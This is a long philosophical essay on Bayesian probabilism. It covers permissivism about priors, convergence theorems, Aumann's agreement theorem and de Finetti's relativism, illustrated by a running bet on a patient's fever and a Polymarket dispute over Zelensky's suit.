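This follows from conditionalization, a principle that most probabilists accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who learns something should drop her credence in every possibility it rules out to zero, then scale up her remaining credences by a common factor until they add up to 1. Three positive results change the two credences as follows.

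| | Physician | Patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After one positive result | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After two | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| After three | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Each result multiplies both their odds by 4, so her odds remain 9.33 times his. The gap between their credences closes only because both are approaching 1. Shared evidence can even widen a gap at first. If the patient's grandmother starts with a credence of 0.01, the first positive result raises it only to 0.04, while it raises his from 0.20 to 0.50.

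We can multiply the ratios like this only if the tests are independent, meaning that once we know whether a patient will reach 38.0 °C, one result doesn't help us predict the others. If the nurse had put the same drop of blood through the same machine three times, the second and third results would have likelihood ratios much closer to 1.

Strong evidence can also leave a credence low. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze 2022) describes a physician who knows that a rash appears on 90 per cent of people with a skin disease and 10 per cent of people without it. The likelihood ratio is 9. But if only one person in 1,000 has the disease, her credence that a patient with the rash has the disease should still be less than 0.01.

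### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the disagreement at nine o'clock came from different evidence. The blood test raised the physician's credence from 0.50 to 0.70, so she gave its result a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Suppose his credence fell from 0.25 to 0.20 after he took his tablet, a likelihood ratio of 3/4. If they share their evidence and accept each other's ratios, her credence falls to 0.64 and his rises to 0.37.

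The remaining gap comes from their priors of 0.50 and 0.25. They may also be able to narrow this gap by talking, because much of what we call a prior is older evidence, and he can tell her about his past colds. If they could share everything they had learned, any remaining difference would come from what philosophers call ur-priors, the credences a person has before any evidence. They can't remove that difference by discussing evidence, but further shared evidence can make it matter less, as the three tests did.

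People can also disagree about what the evidence shows. Suppose the patient believes that a positive result is a sign that his body has already beaten the illness, and so gives it a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The first test then lowers his probability of illness from 0.20 to 0.06 and raises the physician's to 0.90, although both saw the same result. If he reads all three tests this way, he ends at 0.004 and she ends at 0.99. More positive results would widen the gap.

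Evidence about the test itself could bring them back into agreement. Suppose he is 99 per cent sure that the hospital's percentages are the wrong way round, so that only 20 per cent of patients who reach 38.0 °C test positive. The nurse fetches the charts of ten past patients who reached 38.0 °C, and eight had tested positive. Eight positives and two negatives are 4⁸/4², or 4,096, times as probable if the hospital is right as they are if he is right. His credence that the hospital is right should rise from 0.01 to 0.98, and he should then reinterpret tonight's results. This works only if he and the physician agree about how the charts bear on the question. Two people who disagreed about the bearing of every possible observation could not start to resolve their dispute this way.

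Could they disagree like that and both be rational? The philosopher Roger White uses the example of a petrol gauge that reads Full. The reading supports the conclusion that the tank is full if we know the gauge works, and the opposite conclusion if we know someone has reversed the wiring. White thinks that once we specify all this background knowledge, it is hard to see how the same information could have supported something else. Tokhadze defends a weaker principle. If two rational people share all their background evidence, they must agree on whether a result is more probable if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, but they may disagree about how much more probable. If the patient has seen the same records as the physician, he violates this principle by treating the test results as evidence against the hypothesis they support.

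Many subjective Bayesians, who put few or no limits on priors beyond coherence, agree that likelihoods are more public than priors. But priors sometimes affect likelihoods. If a coin is fair, the probability of eight heads in ten tosses is about 0.04 for everyone. If the coin isn't fair, the probability depends on its bias, so people with different credences in the possible biases will assign different likelihoods to the same result. Tokhadze replies that the evidence may then not determine even whether it supports the hypothesis or counts against it, in which case nobody should come to believe or disbelieve the hypothesis because of it.

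### One rational credence or several

Uniqueness is the view that a given body of evidence allows exactly one rational credence in any claim, and permissivism is the view that it sometimes allows more than one. In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Meacham (2013) divides probabilists by how many priors they consider rational. An extreme permissivist accepts every coherent prior, a moderate one rules some of them out, and an impermissivist accepts only one.

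One of White's arguments for uniqueness starts from the premise that if evidence supports a claim, it does so necessarily, and so for everybody. He adds that evidence can't support both a claim and its denial, and that it is rational to believe a claim if and only if one's total evidence supports it. It follows that two people with the same total evidence can't rationally believe opposite things. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, reject the first premise. They accept it where the evidence logically entails or refutes the claim, but hold that in many other cases evidence supports a claim only relative to a person's standards for weighing evidence.

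The first test illustrates another of White's arguments. The nurse begins at 0.50 and the patient at 0.20, and they have the same evidence. After a positive result, by Bayes' rule, the nurse should move to 0.80 and the patient to 0.50. White asks why the nurse shouldn't stay at 0.50 if the patient's starting point was as rational as hers, since she would now be at 0.50 if she had started where he did. Titelbaum and Kopec answer that her own prior commits her to 0.80. Permissivists can hold that different people may rationally begin in different places, but that each person's starting point allows only one rational response to new evidence. Titelbaum and Kopec add that some philosophers doubt whether anyone can justify this demand for consistency over time without uniqueness.

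The argument from arbitrariness seems the hardest to dismiss. White imagines a student who has all the relevant evidence on a question but hasn't yet formed an opinion. She learns that she will acquire standards that lead to the answer yes if she attends MIT, and standards that lead to no if she attends Berkeley. If both sets of standards are rational, she might as well choose her opinion arbitrarily. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that she knows where each set of standards leads, which students already at the two universities may not. A permissivist can therefore say that those students are entitled to their answers while she should suspend judgment. But this reply is harder to apply to an MIT student who hears about Berkeley, because she then has that evidence too. If the question is empirical, she can at least check which university's graduates have made better forecasts.

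The permissivist's case is strongest where evidence is very complex or very sparse. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, describes watching the count two days after the 2020 American presidential election. He and his friends followed the same data, but some were nearly certain that Joe Biden would win and others were not. The uncounted districts favoured Biden, but the experts who said so had just made several bad predictions, and it was unusual for the Democrats to regain the presidency after a single Republican term. There seems to be no single correct way to weigh these considerations.

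The principle of indifference requires people to spread their credence evenly over the possibilities when they have no reason to favour any, but its answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. Pettigrew's six-year-old godson knew only that the candidates were called Joe, Donald and Jo. He could have given each candidate a credence of 1/3, or he could have given 1/2 each to Joe winning and Joe losing, and then split the 1/2 for Joe losing between Donald and Jo. He had no evidence about which division to use. Meacham notes that defenders of uniqueness have mostly relied on a principle like this, because it is hard to see what else would pick out a single prior. He asks what credence a newly created mind with no evidence should have that several thousand chickens are nearby, and neither 0.7 nor 0.1 seems compulsory.

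Pettigrew argues for permissivism on the grounds that people may reasonably take different risks with their beliefs. He adapts an idea from William James, who thought that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that people may give these aims different weights. When we choose a first prior, we have no probabilities yet to calculate an expected score with, but we can still weigh the best possible score against the worst, using a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed and Pettigrew generalises.

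Suppose someone is choosing a credence *x*, no higher than 0.5, that a patient will reach 38.0 °C. The best Brier score she could get is *x*², and the worst is (1 − *x*)². If she gives weight *w* to the best case and 1 − *w* to the worst, she wants to minimise

*wx*² + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)².

If *w* is at least 0.5, the minimum is at *x* = 1 − *w*. A bold person who gives the best case a weight of 0.8 should choose 0.2, though by symmetry 0.8 would do equally well. A cautious person who gives the best case a weight of 0.5 or less should choose 0.5. So different attitudes to risk lead to different priors, and a bold person has more than one prior to choose from. People who update these different priors on the same evidence by Bayes' rule then reach different credences.

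A critic might object that a person's boldness has nothing to do with a patient's temperature. The permissivist has to agree, and reply that without evidence the person must start somewhere. Pettigrew admits that his permissivism is "a rather fragile creature", because slightly stronger versions of his principles would lead to either uniqueness or inconsistency.

### Irrational Ira

The problem of the priors is the question of which priors are rational. If every coherent prior is rational, then people with very strange beliefs can be rational. Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* describes "irrational Ira", who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese. His credences are coherent, and if he follows Bayes' rule, no evidence consistent with that belief will make him less certain. In another version, each green emerald Ira sees makes him less confident that the next will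 be green.

Extreme permissivists have to call Ira rational, which is a good reason to reject extreme permissivism. But it is much easier to rule out bad priors than to find a single good one. One widely accepted principle is that if someone knows only that an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, her credence in it should be 0.5. This excludes some coherent priors but leaves a great many others. The principle of indifference would exclude almost all of those, and Beddor lists Liu (2025) among its current defenders. Beddor further objects to the principle that if we begin by giving equal credence to a world in which past patterns continue and a world in which they don't, even a long run of green emeralds gives us no reason to expect another.

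Beddor proposes judging priors by how accurate they tend to be, measured by averaging the accuracy of a person's prior across all situations relevantly similar to her own. If a claim is true in three-quarters of these situations, the best prior for it is 0.75. This extends Ramsey's idea that the best credence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Ira's prior about the moon is unjustified because the moon isn't made of cheese in worlds like ours. Beddor doesn't always require the best prior, and suggests that the standard should be the highest accuracy a person is capable of on the topic.

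This proposal gives a clear reason for rejecting Ira's priors, but Ira can't use it to discover his mistake, since he would use those same priors to judge which situations are similar to his own. Hard cases also remain, such as one in which a friendly demon arranges Ira's surroundings to match his absurd priors. The priors would be accurate there, but Beddor leaves open whether they would be justified. Either way, the accuracy of Ira's priors depends on what the world around him is like.

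Moderate permissivism seems the most reasonable position at present. Ira's priors are irrational, but nobody has found a convincing principle that leaves only one rational prior.

### Is permissivism a kind of relativism?

Titelbaum and Kopec's permissivism is close to relativism about justification, the view that whether a belief has good grounds depends on a system of standards. They think many claims about what evidence supports are incomplete until we say whose standards we mean, and that the same evidence can support a claim for one rational person and count against it for another. The philosopher Richard Feldman asks what reason people could have for keeping their own standards once they know about the alternatives. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that a person might have reasons other than evidence, such as her goals in inquiry, or might need no reason, because her standards are the point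 of view from which she assesses reasons.

This can fairly be called a limited relativism about justification. A moderate version still rules out many standards. Bertrand Russell worried that without an answer to scepticism about induction, our only ground for condemning a lunatic who believes he is a poached egg would be that he is in a minority. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that permissivists can reject some standards as crazy and still allow more than one.

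Other permissivists are not relativists even about justification. Someone might think that the evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.7, but that rationality only requires people to come near it, because nobody can weigh evidence so precisely. A person who arrives at 0.68 would then still be rational. A permissivist can also hold that the patient and the physician are both rational, and that this is true for everyone, not just by her own standards.

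None of these views makes truth relative. Pettigrew thought his friends' different credences might all be rational, but he also wrote that some would prove more accurate than others once the election had a final result. A rational person can be wrong. If the patient stays below 38.0 °C, the physician's credence of 0.99 will have been a reasonable response to the tests but a very inaccurate forecast.

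### What happens in the long run

Probabilists often defend free priors by saying that enough evidence will remove the differences between people's credences. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a precise version of this claim. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, explains the theorem. Suppose the patient and the physician observe the same endless series of nights, update by conditionalization, and give zero credence to the same courses of events. Then each should have a credence of 1 that their forecasts about everything still to come will eventually be arbitrarily close.

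If the patient gives zero credence to every possibility the physician rules out, and to some she doesn't, he should still be certain that their forecasts will merge. She need not be certain, because the truth may be one of the possibilities that only he has ruled out.

This condition matters because Bayesian updating cannot raise a prior of zero. Someone who begins with a credence of one in a million that the patient will reach 38.0 °C needs ten positive tests to reach roughly even odds, because each test multiplies the odds by four and 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. Someone who begins at zero stays at zero however many tests are positive. If he then sees 38.2 on the display, he has to conclude that the thermometer is faulty. If he also gave zero credence to the display ever showing such a number, Bayes' rule gives no answer because it requires dividing zero by zero.

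Even for people who rule out the same things, the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement by any particular time. Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, points out that it concerns the infinite limit and gives no general bound on how long agreement will take. The patient and the physician, who have until midnight, may still disagree by then. For any number of tests, a low enough prior will keep someone's probability below 0.5 after all of them.

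People whose forecasts have merged may still disagree about what produces the observations. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, imagines someone who hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and has to work out whether it favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal only the bias. Two listeners could therefore agree about every future toss and disagree forever about which coin it is. Their disagreement doesn't make it a nickel for one and a dime for the other, since either of them could look at the coin and find out. The theorem describes when opinions converge, and probabilists don't have to define truth as what opinions converge on.

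### Certain of one's own success

Related theorems imply that a probabilist should be certain of reaching the truth, as well as of agreeing with others. Belot thinks this certainty is a serious defect. He considers questions about endless sequences of observations that no finite number of observations can settle. For example, suppose the patient lives forever and the physician records each night whether the patient's temperature reaches 38.0 °C. Will the result eventually stop changing from night to night?

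Any record so far is compatible with either answer. Suppose the physician is open-minded, meaning that whatever has happened so far, some continuations would bring her credence in "yes" to at least 0.5 and others would bring it below 0.5. Then we can construct a series of nights that takes her credence to at least 0.5, then below it, then back up again, without end. She will never settle on either answer, though one of them is true.

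Belot argues that such series are typical, using a mathematical notion of size that doesn't depend on probability. The notion can be illustrated by a game in which two players take turns adding any finite number of nights to the record. One wants the physician to keep changing her mind forever, and the other wants to prevent it. The player who wants her to keep changing her mind can always win, because on every turn he can add enough nights to push her credence above 0.5 and back below it. Yet the laws of probability require her to have zero credence that she will meet a record on which she fails in the long run.

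A similar problem affects nightly forecasts, whether or not the forecaster is open-minded. Suppose the patient's temperature reaches 38.0 °C on exactly those nights when the physician's credence in that outcome is below 0.5. Her Brier score will then be 0.25 or worse every night, even though she had to be certain before the series began that her forecasts would not keep failing this way.

Belot rejects two Bayesian replies in advance. The first dismisses the troublesome series as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream. The comparison is poor because the physician sees every night of the series, and observation eventually rules out every false description of it. The second reply forbids open-minded priors. Belot finds it implausible that rationality should require the physician to settle such a question irrevocably after finitely many nights, and the problem with nightly forecasts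 would remain.

A better reply questions Belot's notion of size. *Pride and Probability* emphasises that his "typical" is topological, not probabilistic. Belot notes that every prior over such a space gives zero probability to some topologically large set, so the two notions were bound to conflict. This case troubles him because the set contains the physician's failures, which she has every reason to care about.

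The philosopher Adam Elga answers Belot's argument another way, by giving up countable additivity, an assumption behind the theorems. This assumption extends the rule for adding the credences of exclusive claims from finite lists to infinite ones. A probabilist who requires only the finite rule can allow people to doubt that they will reach the truth. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* strengthens Belot's argument and then answers it by extending Elga's reply.

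Even without Belot's notion of size, there is a practical reason for modesty. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, nobody can include every possible truth in a prior, and the usual convergence results apply only if the starting assumptions fit the situation. Strict conditionalization leaves no room for revising those assumptions when they begin to look wrong. Real physicians do revise their assumptions, for example when they think of an illness they hadn't considered.

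Belot's objection is a good reason not to offer convergence theorems as a guarantee of success. It doesn't help the relativist, because the physician fails only if there is a fact about the whole series of nights that her credences don't settle on.

### Agreeing to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and update by conditionalization, and their resulting credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, even if the two have different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

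Suppose the patient and the physician both start with a credence of 0.50. In separate rooms, she sees a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 4, and he sees a negative result from another test with a ratio of 1/4. She announces a credence of 0.80, and he announces 0.20. If each knows how the other's test works, each can infer the other's result from the announcement without being shown the evidence. The two results cancel out, so both return to 0.50.

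Now suppose their priors are 0.70 and 0.20, and each knows the other's. After the same results as before, she announces 0.90 and he announces 0.06. Each again works out what the other has seen, and they return to 0.70 and 0.20. They now share all the evidence from the tests, and each knows exactly why the other disagrees, but neither has to change their probability. Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't have a common prior.

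Rational people must have a common prior if uniqueness is true, meaning that only one ur-prior is rational. In that case they can't knowingly persist in different credences, but they can if permissivism is true, because their priors may differ. The theorem doesn't guarantee that people who agree are well informed. Suppose a patient will reach 38.0 °C if and only if he has exactly one of two markers in his blood, and each marker is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the other. The physician tests for one marker and the nurse for the other. Each announces a credence of 0.50 that he will reach that temperature, so they agree, although they could work out the answer by combining their results.

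### Whether free priors bring back "true for me"

The relativist can reply that probabilists allow rational people to start with almost any priors. Agreement is certain only for people who rule out the same things, and only in the infinitely long run. Some disagreements about priors may never end, and there may be no neutral way to say who is right. The relativist concludes that the probabilist has replaced "true for me" with "rational for me", which serves the same purpose.

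Critics of subjective Bayesianism in science have a similar worry. Sprenger quotes the medical methodologist Lemuel Moyé, who fears that opinions with no basis in fact will enter research through the "back door" of the prior. Sprenger replies that the main rival school of statistics needs personal judgment too. When the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events, the strength of his evidence depended on whether the test counted only scores above chance or scores on both sides of it. Bem's critics also demanded stronger evidence than usual because the claim was extraordinary, and a Bayesian would express that demand as a low prior. If everyone relies on such judgments, it is better to state them openly. A scientist can also report a likelihood ratio and let readers apply it to their own priors, though the ratio sometimes depends on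 a prior too, as it does when one hypothesis is that a coin is biased by an unspecified amount.

This answers the complaint about science better than it answers the relativist, who welcomes the claim that everybody relies on personal judgment. The reply to the relativist is that a prior is a credence in a proposition, and the patient and the physician have different priors in the same proposition. If his 0.20 concerned what will be true for him and her 0.70 what will be true for her, they would have no disagreement for shared evidence to reduce. The physician could coherently accept both numbers, and the positive tests would raise both only if what is true for him were correlated with what is true for her.

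Choosing a prior doesn't give anyone control over the result. The patient who reads all three tests backwards ends with a credence of 0.004. His Brier score will be almost perfect if he stays below 38.0 °C and about 0.99, nearly the worst possible, if he doesn't. His prior is the same in both cases. "Rational for me" therefore can't replace "true for me", because a person can be fully rational by his own standards and still be wrong.

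The relativist's rejoinder is partly right. Probabilists have no argument that would persuade Ira, and evidence may never settle some questions between people who start far apart. But Ira thinks that the moon is made of green cheese, not that it is made of cheese for him, and he thinks that everyone else is mistaken. Free priors can make a disagreement permanent, but someone in it can still be mistaken, which relativism about truth would rule out. If a patient gives zero credence to ever reaching 38.0 °C and the thermometer shows 38.2, he will still owe the physician £1 on the ticket he sold her.

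## Does settling a bet require a world independent of the bettors?

The probabilist's reply to relativism assumes that a bet has a result that doesn't depend on the bettors' opinions. Bruno de Finetti, one of the main founders of probabilism, called himself a relativist and rejected the natural explanation for this, which is that the bettors live in a world independent of them.

### De Finetti's relativism

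In *Probabilism*, an essay published in Italian in 1931, de Finetti (1989) argued that truth cannot be a match between our thoughts and something outside them, because we can never get outside our thoughts to compare the two. He took the point from the critic Adriano Tilgher, who described thought as a biological function that helps us find our way through life, not as a mirror of reality. De Finetti thought it meaningless to say that there is an external world, but he did not conclude that there is none. He argued that we have to think of an object to call it independent of us, and so we make it depend on us.

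This is a poor argument. The physician has to think of the thermometer to call it independent of her, and that thought depends on her, but it doesn't follow that the thermometer does.

De Finetti also reached this view through a remark by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had written that a physicist making a prediction is in the position of a gambler weighing his chances. De Finetti agreed with every word and thought that the idea, followed to its end, leads to "relativism and absolute subjectivism". He said Poincaré had not followed it that far because the conclusion horrified him.

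But de Finetti kept a standard for truth that Protagoras gave up. When a claim concerns whether some event happens, he wrote, "I always know in what circumstances I must call such a proposition true". He didn't mind whether we say that these circumstances belong to an external reality or consist only of our sensations. He compared people who insist on calling them external reality to an English speaker who complains that Germans are mistaken to call the moon "Mond", because it is the moon.

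He also held that we passively receive what he called sensations of brute fact, but actively form opinions about causes and probabilities. The patient may firmly believe that his temperature will stay below 38.0 °C, but the belief doesn't give him the sensation of seeing a low number on the display.

De Finetti's relativism therefore went much further about probabilities than about events. He asked what it would mean to say that someone who calls castor oil the most delicious drink is wrong. He thought the same about someone who gives one lottery number a better chance than another, or who expects a war after every eclipse. He was willing to call such people crazy or superstitious, but he admitted that he was only reporting how far their state of mind was from his own. But the superstitious man can find out as well as anyone whether a war followed last year's eclipse.

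The essay ends with praise for fascism, which de Finetti saw as a revolt against absolute truths in politics. He cited a 1921 article in which Mussolini had made the same connection. This example is a reason to be cautious about recommending relativism on the grounds that it makes us tolerant.

### Why no experience proves a probability wrong

According to de Finetti, no experience can prove that someone's probability for an event was right or wrong. This seems to conflict with keeping score. Suppose the physician gives a probability of 0.7 on a hundred nights that look alike to her, and only 20 of the patients have a fever (38.0 °C or higher). If the probability of a fever were 0.7 each night, independently of the other nights, the probability of 20 or fewer would be less than one in a trillion trillion. Most people would say the record proves her wrong.

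De Finetti answered that an improbable result is still a possible one. Whatever happens over the hundred nights, the exact sequence of fevers was extremely improbable beforehand, so improbability alone can't refute anybody. It doesn't help to say that the frequency of fevers is practically certain to be close to the true probability, because practical certainty is just a high probability, and we were trying to find out what a probability is.

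He also doubted that people hold the opinion which such a record is supposed to refute. If the physician considers the nights independent, 80 nights without a fever give her no reason to change her mind, and she will say 0.7 about the next patient too. If she would change her mind, she didn't consider them independent. Her real opinion was probably that any two sequences with the same number of fevers are equally probable, whatever the order. Statisticians call this exchangeability, and it lets people learn from frequencies by Bayes' rule. For example, if the physician's initial opinion carries as much weight as ten earlier nights with seven fevers, she should now give the next patient a probability of (7 + 20)/(10 + 100), or about 0.25. She can change her forecast this way without saying that experience refuted the old one.

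We can still score her. Her average Brier score is 0.41, against 0.16 for a constant forecast of 0.2, and anyone can check both numbers from the forecasts and the thermometer readings. The Brier score compares her 0.7 with the fevers, whereas proving her wrong in the sense de Finetti rejected would require comparing it with a true probability. The score also doesn't prove that 0.2 will continue to do better, which is a further forecast, though a very reasonable one. The comparison with the fevers is enough for the reply to relativism, because it shows that a forecast can do badly by a standard the forecaster doesn't control.

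De Finetti's claim is least convincing for extreme credences. He pointed out that a probability of 1 is not the same as logical certainty, so an event with a probability of 0 might happen. But if a patient would have staked everything he owned against having a fever and then sees 38.2 on the thermometer, he has surely made some kind of mistake.

### His later position

In 1931 de Finetti said that a proposition is true if the speaker really has the impression that he wants to express by it. A speaker could apply this test alone. De Finetti later asked for a more public test. Elliot (2019), in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*, quotes him as writing in 1974 that a statement has objective meaning if a well-determined observation, which must be at least conceivable, would show whether it is true or false. On Elliot's reading, such a statement is objective because anybody can carry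 out the check and get the same result. Elliot traces the idea to the Italian pragmatists Giovanni Vailati and Mario Calderoni, who wanted people to state their assertions in a way that depended less on individual impressions.

De Finetti's tone about probabilities also changed. Elliot concedes that "anything goes" may have been close to de Finetti's view in 1931. By the 1970s, de Finetti was giving long advice on how to choose a probability. He told people to look for possibilities they had missed, compare the case with others, and ask why other people judged it differently. According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, he warned equally against thinking that a subjective choice needs no effort and against letting a mechanical procedure make it. He still held that no fact could compel the choice.

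Berkovitz interprets de Finetti's mature theory as instrumentalist, meaning that probabilities are tools for managing uncertainty. De Finetti later thought that people could use these tools whatever they believed about realism or about solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. He had already told readers in a 1931 note that they could accept his account of probability without his account of reality. Someone who believes in an independent world can therefore use everything he taught about bets.

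De Finetti remained impatient with the idea that science gets closer to the truth. He told the philosopher Alberto Mura that if we knew where the truth was, we would go straight there, and if we don't know where it is, we can't know how far away we are. This argument is too hasty. At ten o'clock the physician doesn't know what the night's highest reading will be, but she can reasonably expect 38.1 to be closer than 41.0. At midnight she can measure how far off each guess was. As Berkovitz notes, de Finetti himself used the Brier score to measure how successfully probabilities track events. His remark has more force against general theories, because we may never learn whether they are true.

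### Three accounts of settlement

We now have two accounts of what settles the bet on the patient's temperature, and the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce suggested a third:

- A realist says that the patient's temperature settles it, whether or not anyone ever finds out what it was.
- De Finetti says that an agreed observation is enough, and that it is meaningless to ask what stands behind the observation.
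- A follower of Peirce says that the truth is whatever opinion all inquirers would eventually reach.

Suppose the display shows 38.2 °C at midnight, everyone accepts it, and the patient pays the physician £1 for her ticket. Nobody knows that the thermometer reads 0.4 °C too high, so the patient's real temperature is 37.8 °C.

The realist can easily explain this story. Everyone in the room is wrong about his temperature, and if the thermometer is lost they may be wrong forever. The payment may still be correct, because the ticket could have been a bet on the reading rather than on the temperature itself. The truth does not vary from person to person, since his temperature was 37.8 °C no matter who considers the question.

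De Finetti can give most of the same account. He requires an observation to settle the bet, not just agreement. If the nurse tests the thermometer the next morning in water at a known temperature and finds the fault, de Finetti can say that they were all mistaken at midnight, but he cannot make sense of a mistake that no conceivable observation would reveal.

His early view leaves some room for private truths. If the patient has the impression of seeing 37.6 and the physician has the impression of seeing 38.2, each can truly report an impression, and nothing outside their impressions shows who has misread the display. But they are reporting different things, as two people would be if each felt a private wind, so no single proposition is true for one and false for the other. His later view leaves less room, because a check that gave every person a different result would hardly count as a well-determined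 observation.

A realist can object that de Finetti can't explain why people's observations agree. Poincaré made a similar point about insurance companies, which rely on supposedly subjective probabilities and yet pay real dividends. De Finetti replied that if the shareholders were already practically certain of a dividend, they have nothing to explain when it arrives. That is a good reason for them not to be surprised, but it doesn't explain why a nurse and a physician who haven't spoken both write down 38.2. The obvious explanation is that they looked at the same display. De Finetti would accept this as a convenient way of talking, since he compared the external world to a screen on which we project our sensations. The realist's explanation seems better to me than none, but the physician can collect on her bet under either description.

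The Peircean account is harder to state. Douven, Horsten and Romeijn (2010), in *Probabilist Antirealism*, turn it into a definition. They imagine a community of people whose credences are coherent, who rule out nothing but contradictions before they see any evidence, and who update by Bayes' rule. They begin with reports of observations, and say that such a report is true if anybody would be certain of it in circumstances good enough for judging it. To judge whether there is a chair in a study, for instance, one should be in the room, sober, with good eyesight and the lights on. They reject the simpler rule that a report is true if somebody, at some time, is certain of it, because one person could be certain of a report and another certain of its denial, and the report and its denial would then both be true.

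For basic theoretical claims, they define truth by the limit of opinion. Such a claim is true if every member's credence in it approaches 1 as the accepted evidence grows without end, and false if every member's credence approaches 0. Otherwise it is neither.

An example found by Timothy Williamson, which Douven and colleagues print in an appendix, suggests that the members could all agree in the long run and still be wrong. In a version with ravens, suppose that every raven is black and that, on the evidence the community happens to collect, each member's credence that the next raven is black is 2/(*n* + 3) after *n* black ones. The credence starts at 2/3 and falls towards 0, reaching 1/2 after one black raven and 2/5 after two. These credences are perverse but coherent. Nobody's credence that all ravens are black can be higher than their credence that the next one is, so the whole community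 becomes ever more confident that some raven isn't black, even though every raven it inspects is black.

If the truth of a general claim depends on the truth of its instances, "all ravens are black" is true here even though everyone converges on its denial. If the limit of opinion decides general claims directly, "all ravens are black" is false even though each raven is black. Douven and colleagues lean towards the second option and consider that result tolerable. They also hope that a stricter standard of rationality might exclude such inquirers. The case for excluding them is good, because their forecasts about the next raven get worse with every black raven they see. But then observation corrects the community's opinion, and that opinion doesn't define what is true.

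The Peircean account does not make truth relative to individuals. If the patient and the physician never converge on a theoretical claim, it has no truth-value, rather than being true for him and false for her. The account does make truth relative to the order in which evidence arrives, because the same evidence in a different order may lead a community to different conclusions. Douven and colleagues think an antirealist should accept this as a matter of course. Still, it is strange to think that whether electrons have a negative charge might depend on which experiment somebody did first. If evidence could distinguish every possible state of affairs from every other, a convergence theorem would make it almost certain that the same claims are true on both the Peircean and realist accounts, so the difference between them would disappear in practice.

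A bettor cannot win on any of these accounts by believing that she will. A bet therefore requires a result independent of what the bettors think it will be, but not one independent of every possible observation, the kind of independence that de Finetti found meaningless.

### When the patient rejects the thermometer

Instead of paying, the patient might say that the thermometer is broken, and he could do so without contradicting himself. Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction from the claim that the patient stayed below 38.0 °C, we have to assume that the thermometer works, that the nurse placed it properly, and that he hadn't just drunk hot tea. A reading of 38.2 °C shows only that the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false.

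Probabilists handle the problem by spreading their credence over the combinations. Suppose the patient starts with a credence of 0.2 that he will reach 38.0 °C and 0.05 that the thermometer is faulty, and treats the two as independent. He thinks that a working thermometer is always right and that a faulty one shows 38.0 or more half the time, whatever his temperature is. The table shows what he should think after the thermometer shows 38.0 or more.

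| Possibility | Credence before | Probability of such a reading | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 38.0 °C, thermometer works | 0.19 | 1 | 0.884 |
| Reaches 38.0 °C, thermometer faulty | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.023 |
| Stays below, thermometer works | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays below, thermometer faulty | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.093 |

His credence that the thermometer is faulty rises from 0.05 to 0.12, so the reading gives him some reason for suspicion. But his credence that he reached 38.0 °C rises much more, from 0.20 to 0.91.

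A more suspicious man could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose he starts with a credence of only 0.02 that he will reach 38.0 °C and 0.2 that the thermometer is faulty. After the same reading, his credence should be 0.86 that it is faulty and only 0.16 that he reached 38.0 °C. The nurse can then bring a second thermometer and a third. If he trusts each as little as the first and expects their faults to be independent, high readings from them raise his credence that he reached 38.0 °C to 0.62 and then 0.94.

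The patient may reply that all the hospital's thermometers read high. This would explain the three readings, but it also implies that the nurse, who feels well, will seem to have a fever when she takes her own temperature. Each new excuse commits him to further predictions about what people will see. If he assigns zero probability to the thermometers working, nothing will persuade him that they do, but that is because of his prior, not because the thermometers work for the physician and fail for him.

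Everyone who runs a test relies on something they aren't testing at that moment. A physician who takes a patient's temperature, for example, assumes that the thermometer works. A relativist might say that the result is therefore true only relative to the assumptions. We can accept this if it means that the conclusion follows only if the assumptions hold. But whether the thermometer works depends on the thermometer, and the patient and the physician can both be wrong about it in the same way.

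Bettors can avoid much of this trouble by betting on what the display will show. The ticket then pays at a reading of 38.2 even if the thermometer is faulty. The physician shouldn't decide on treatment in the same way, because a drug acts on the patient's body and not on the display. De Finetti's own standard for an agreed check was flexible. According to Berkovitz, he thought verifiability was a matter of degree and deliberately left it undefined so that people could adapt it to their problem.

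### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

Bettors can agree on every observation and still disagree about who has won. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket offered a contract on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The contract would pay "yes" if someone photographed or filmed him in one, and a consensus of credible reporting would decide. In late June he went to a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket with matching trousers. Many news organisations called this a suit, but other people thought it looked too much like the military-style clothes he had worn since the Russian invasion.

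The contract's trading volume was more than $200 million by the time it closed, although that figure counts the same money each time it changes hands. The dispute went to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who earn rewards for voting with the majority. They decided the answer was "no", and people who had bet on "yes" complained bitterly.

Both sides had seen the same photographs and agreed on what Zelensky had worn, but they disagreed about whether the word "suit" covers a matching jacket and trousers of that cut. A sharper photograph would not have helped. "Yes" would probably have won easily if the contract had required a jacket and trousers of the same cloth, and "no" would probably have won if it had required a conventional business suit with a tie.

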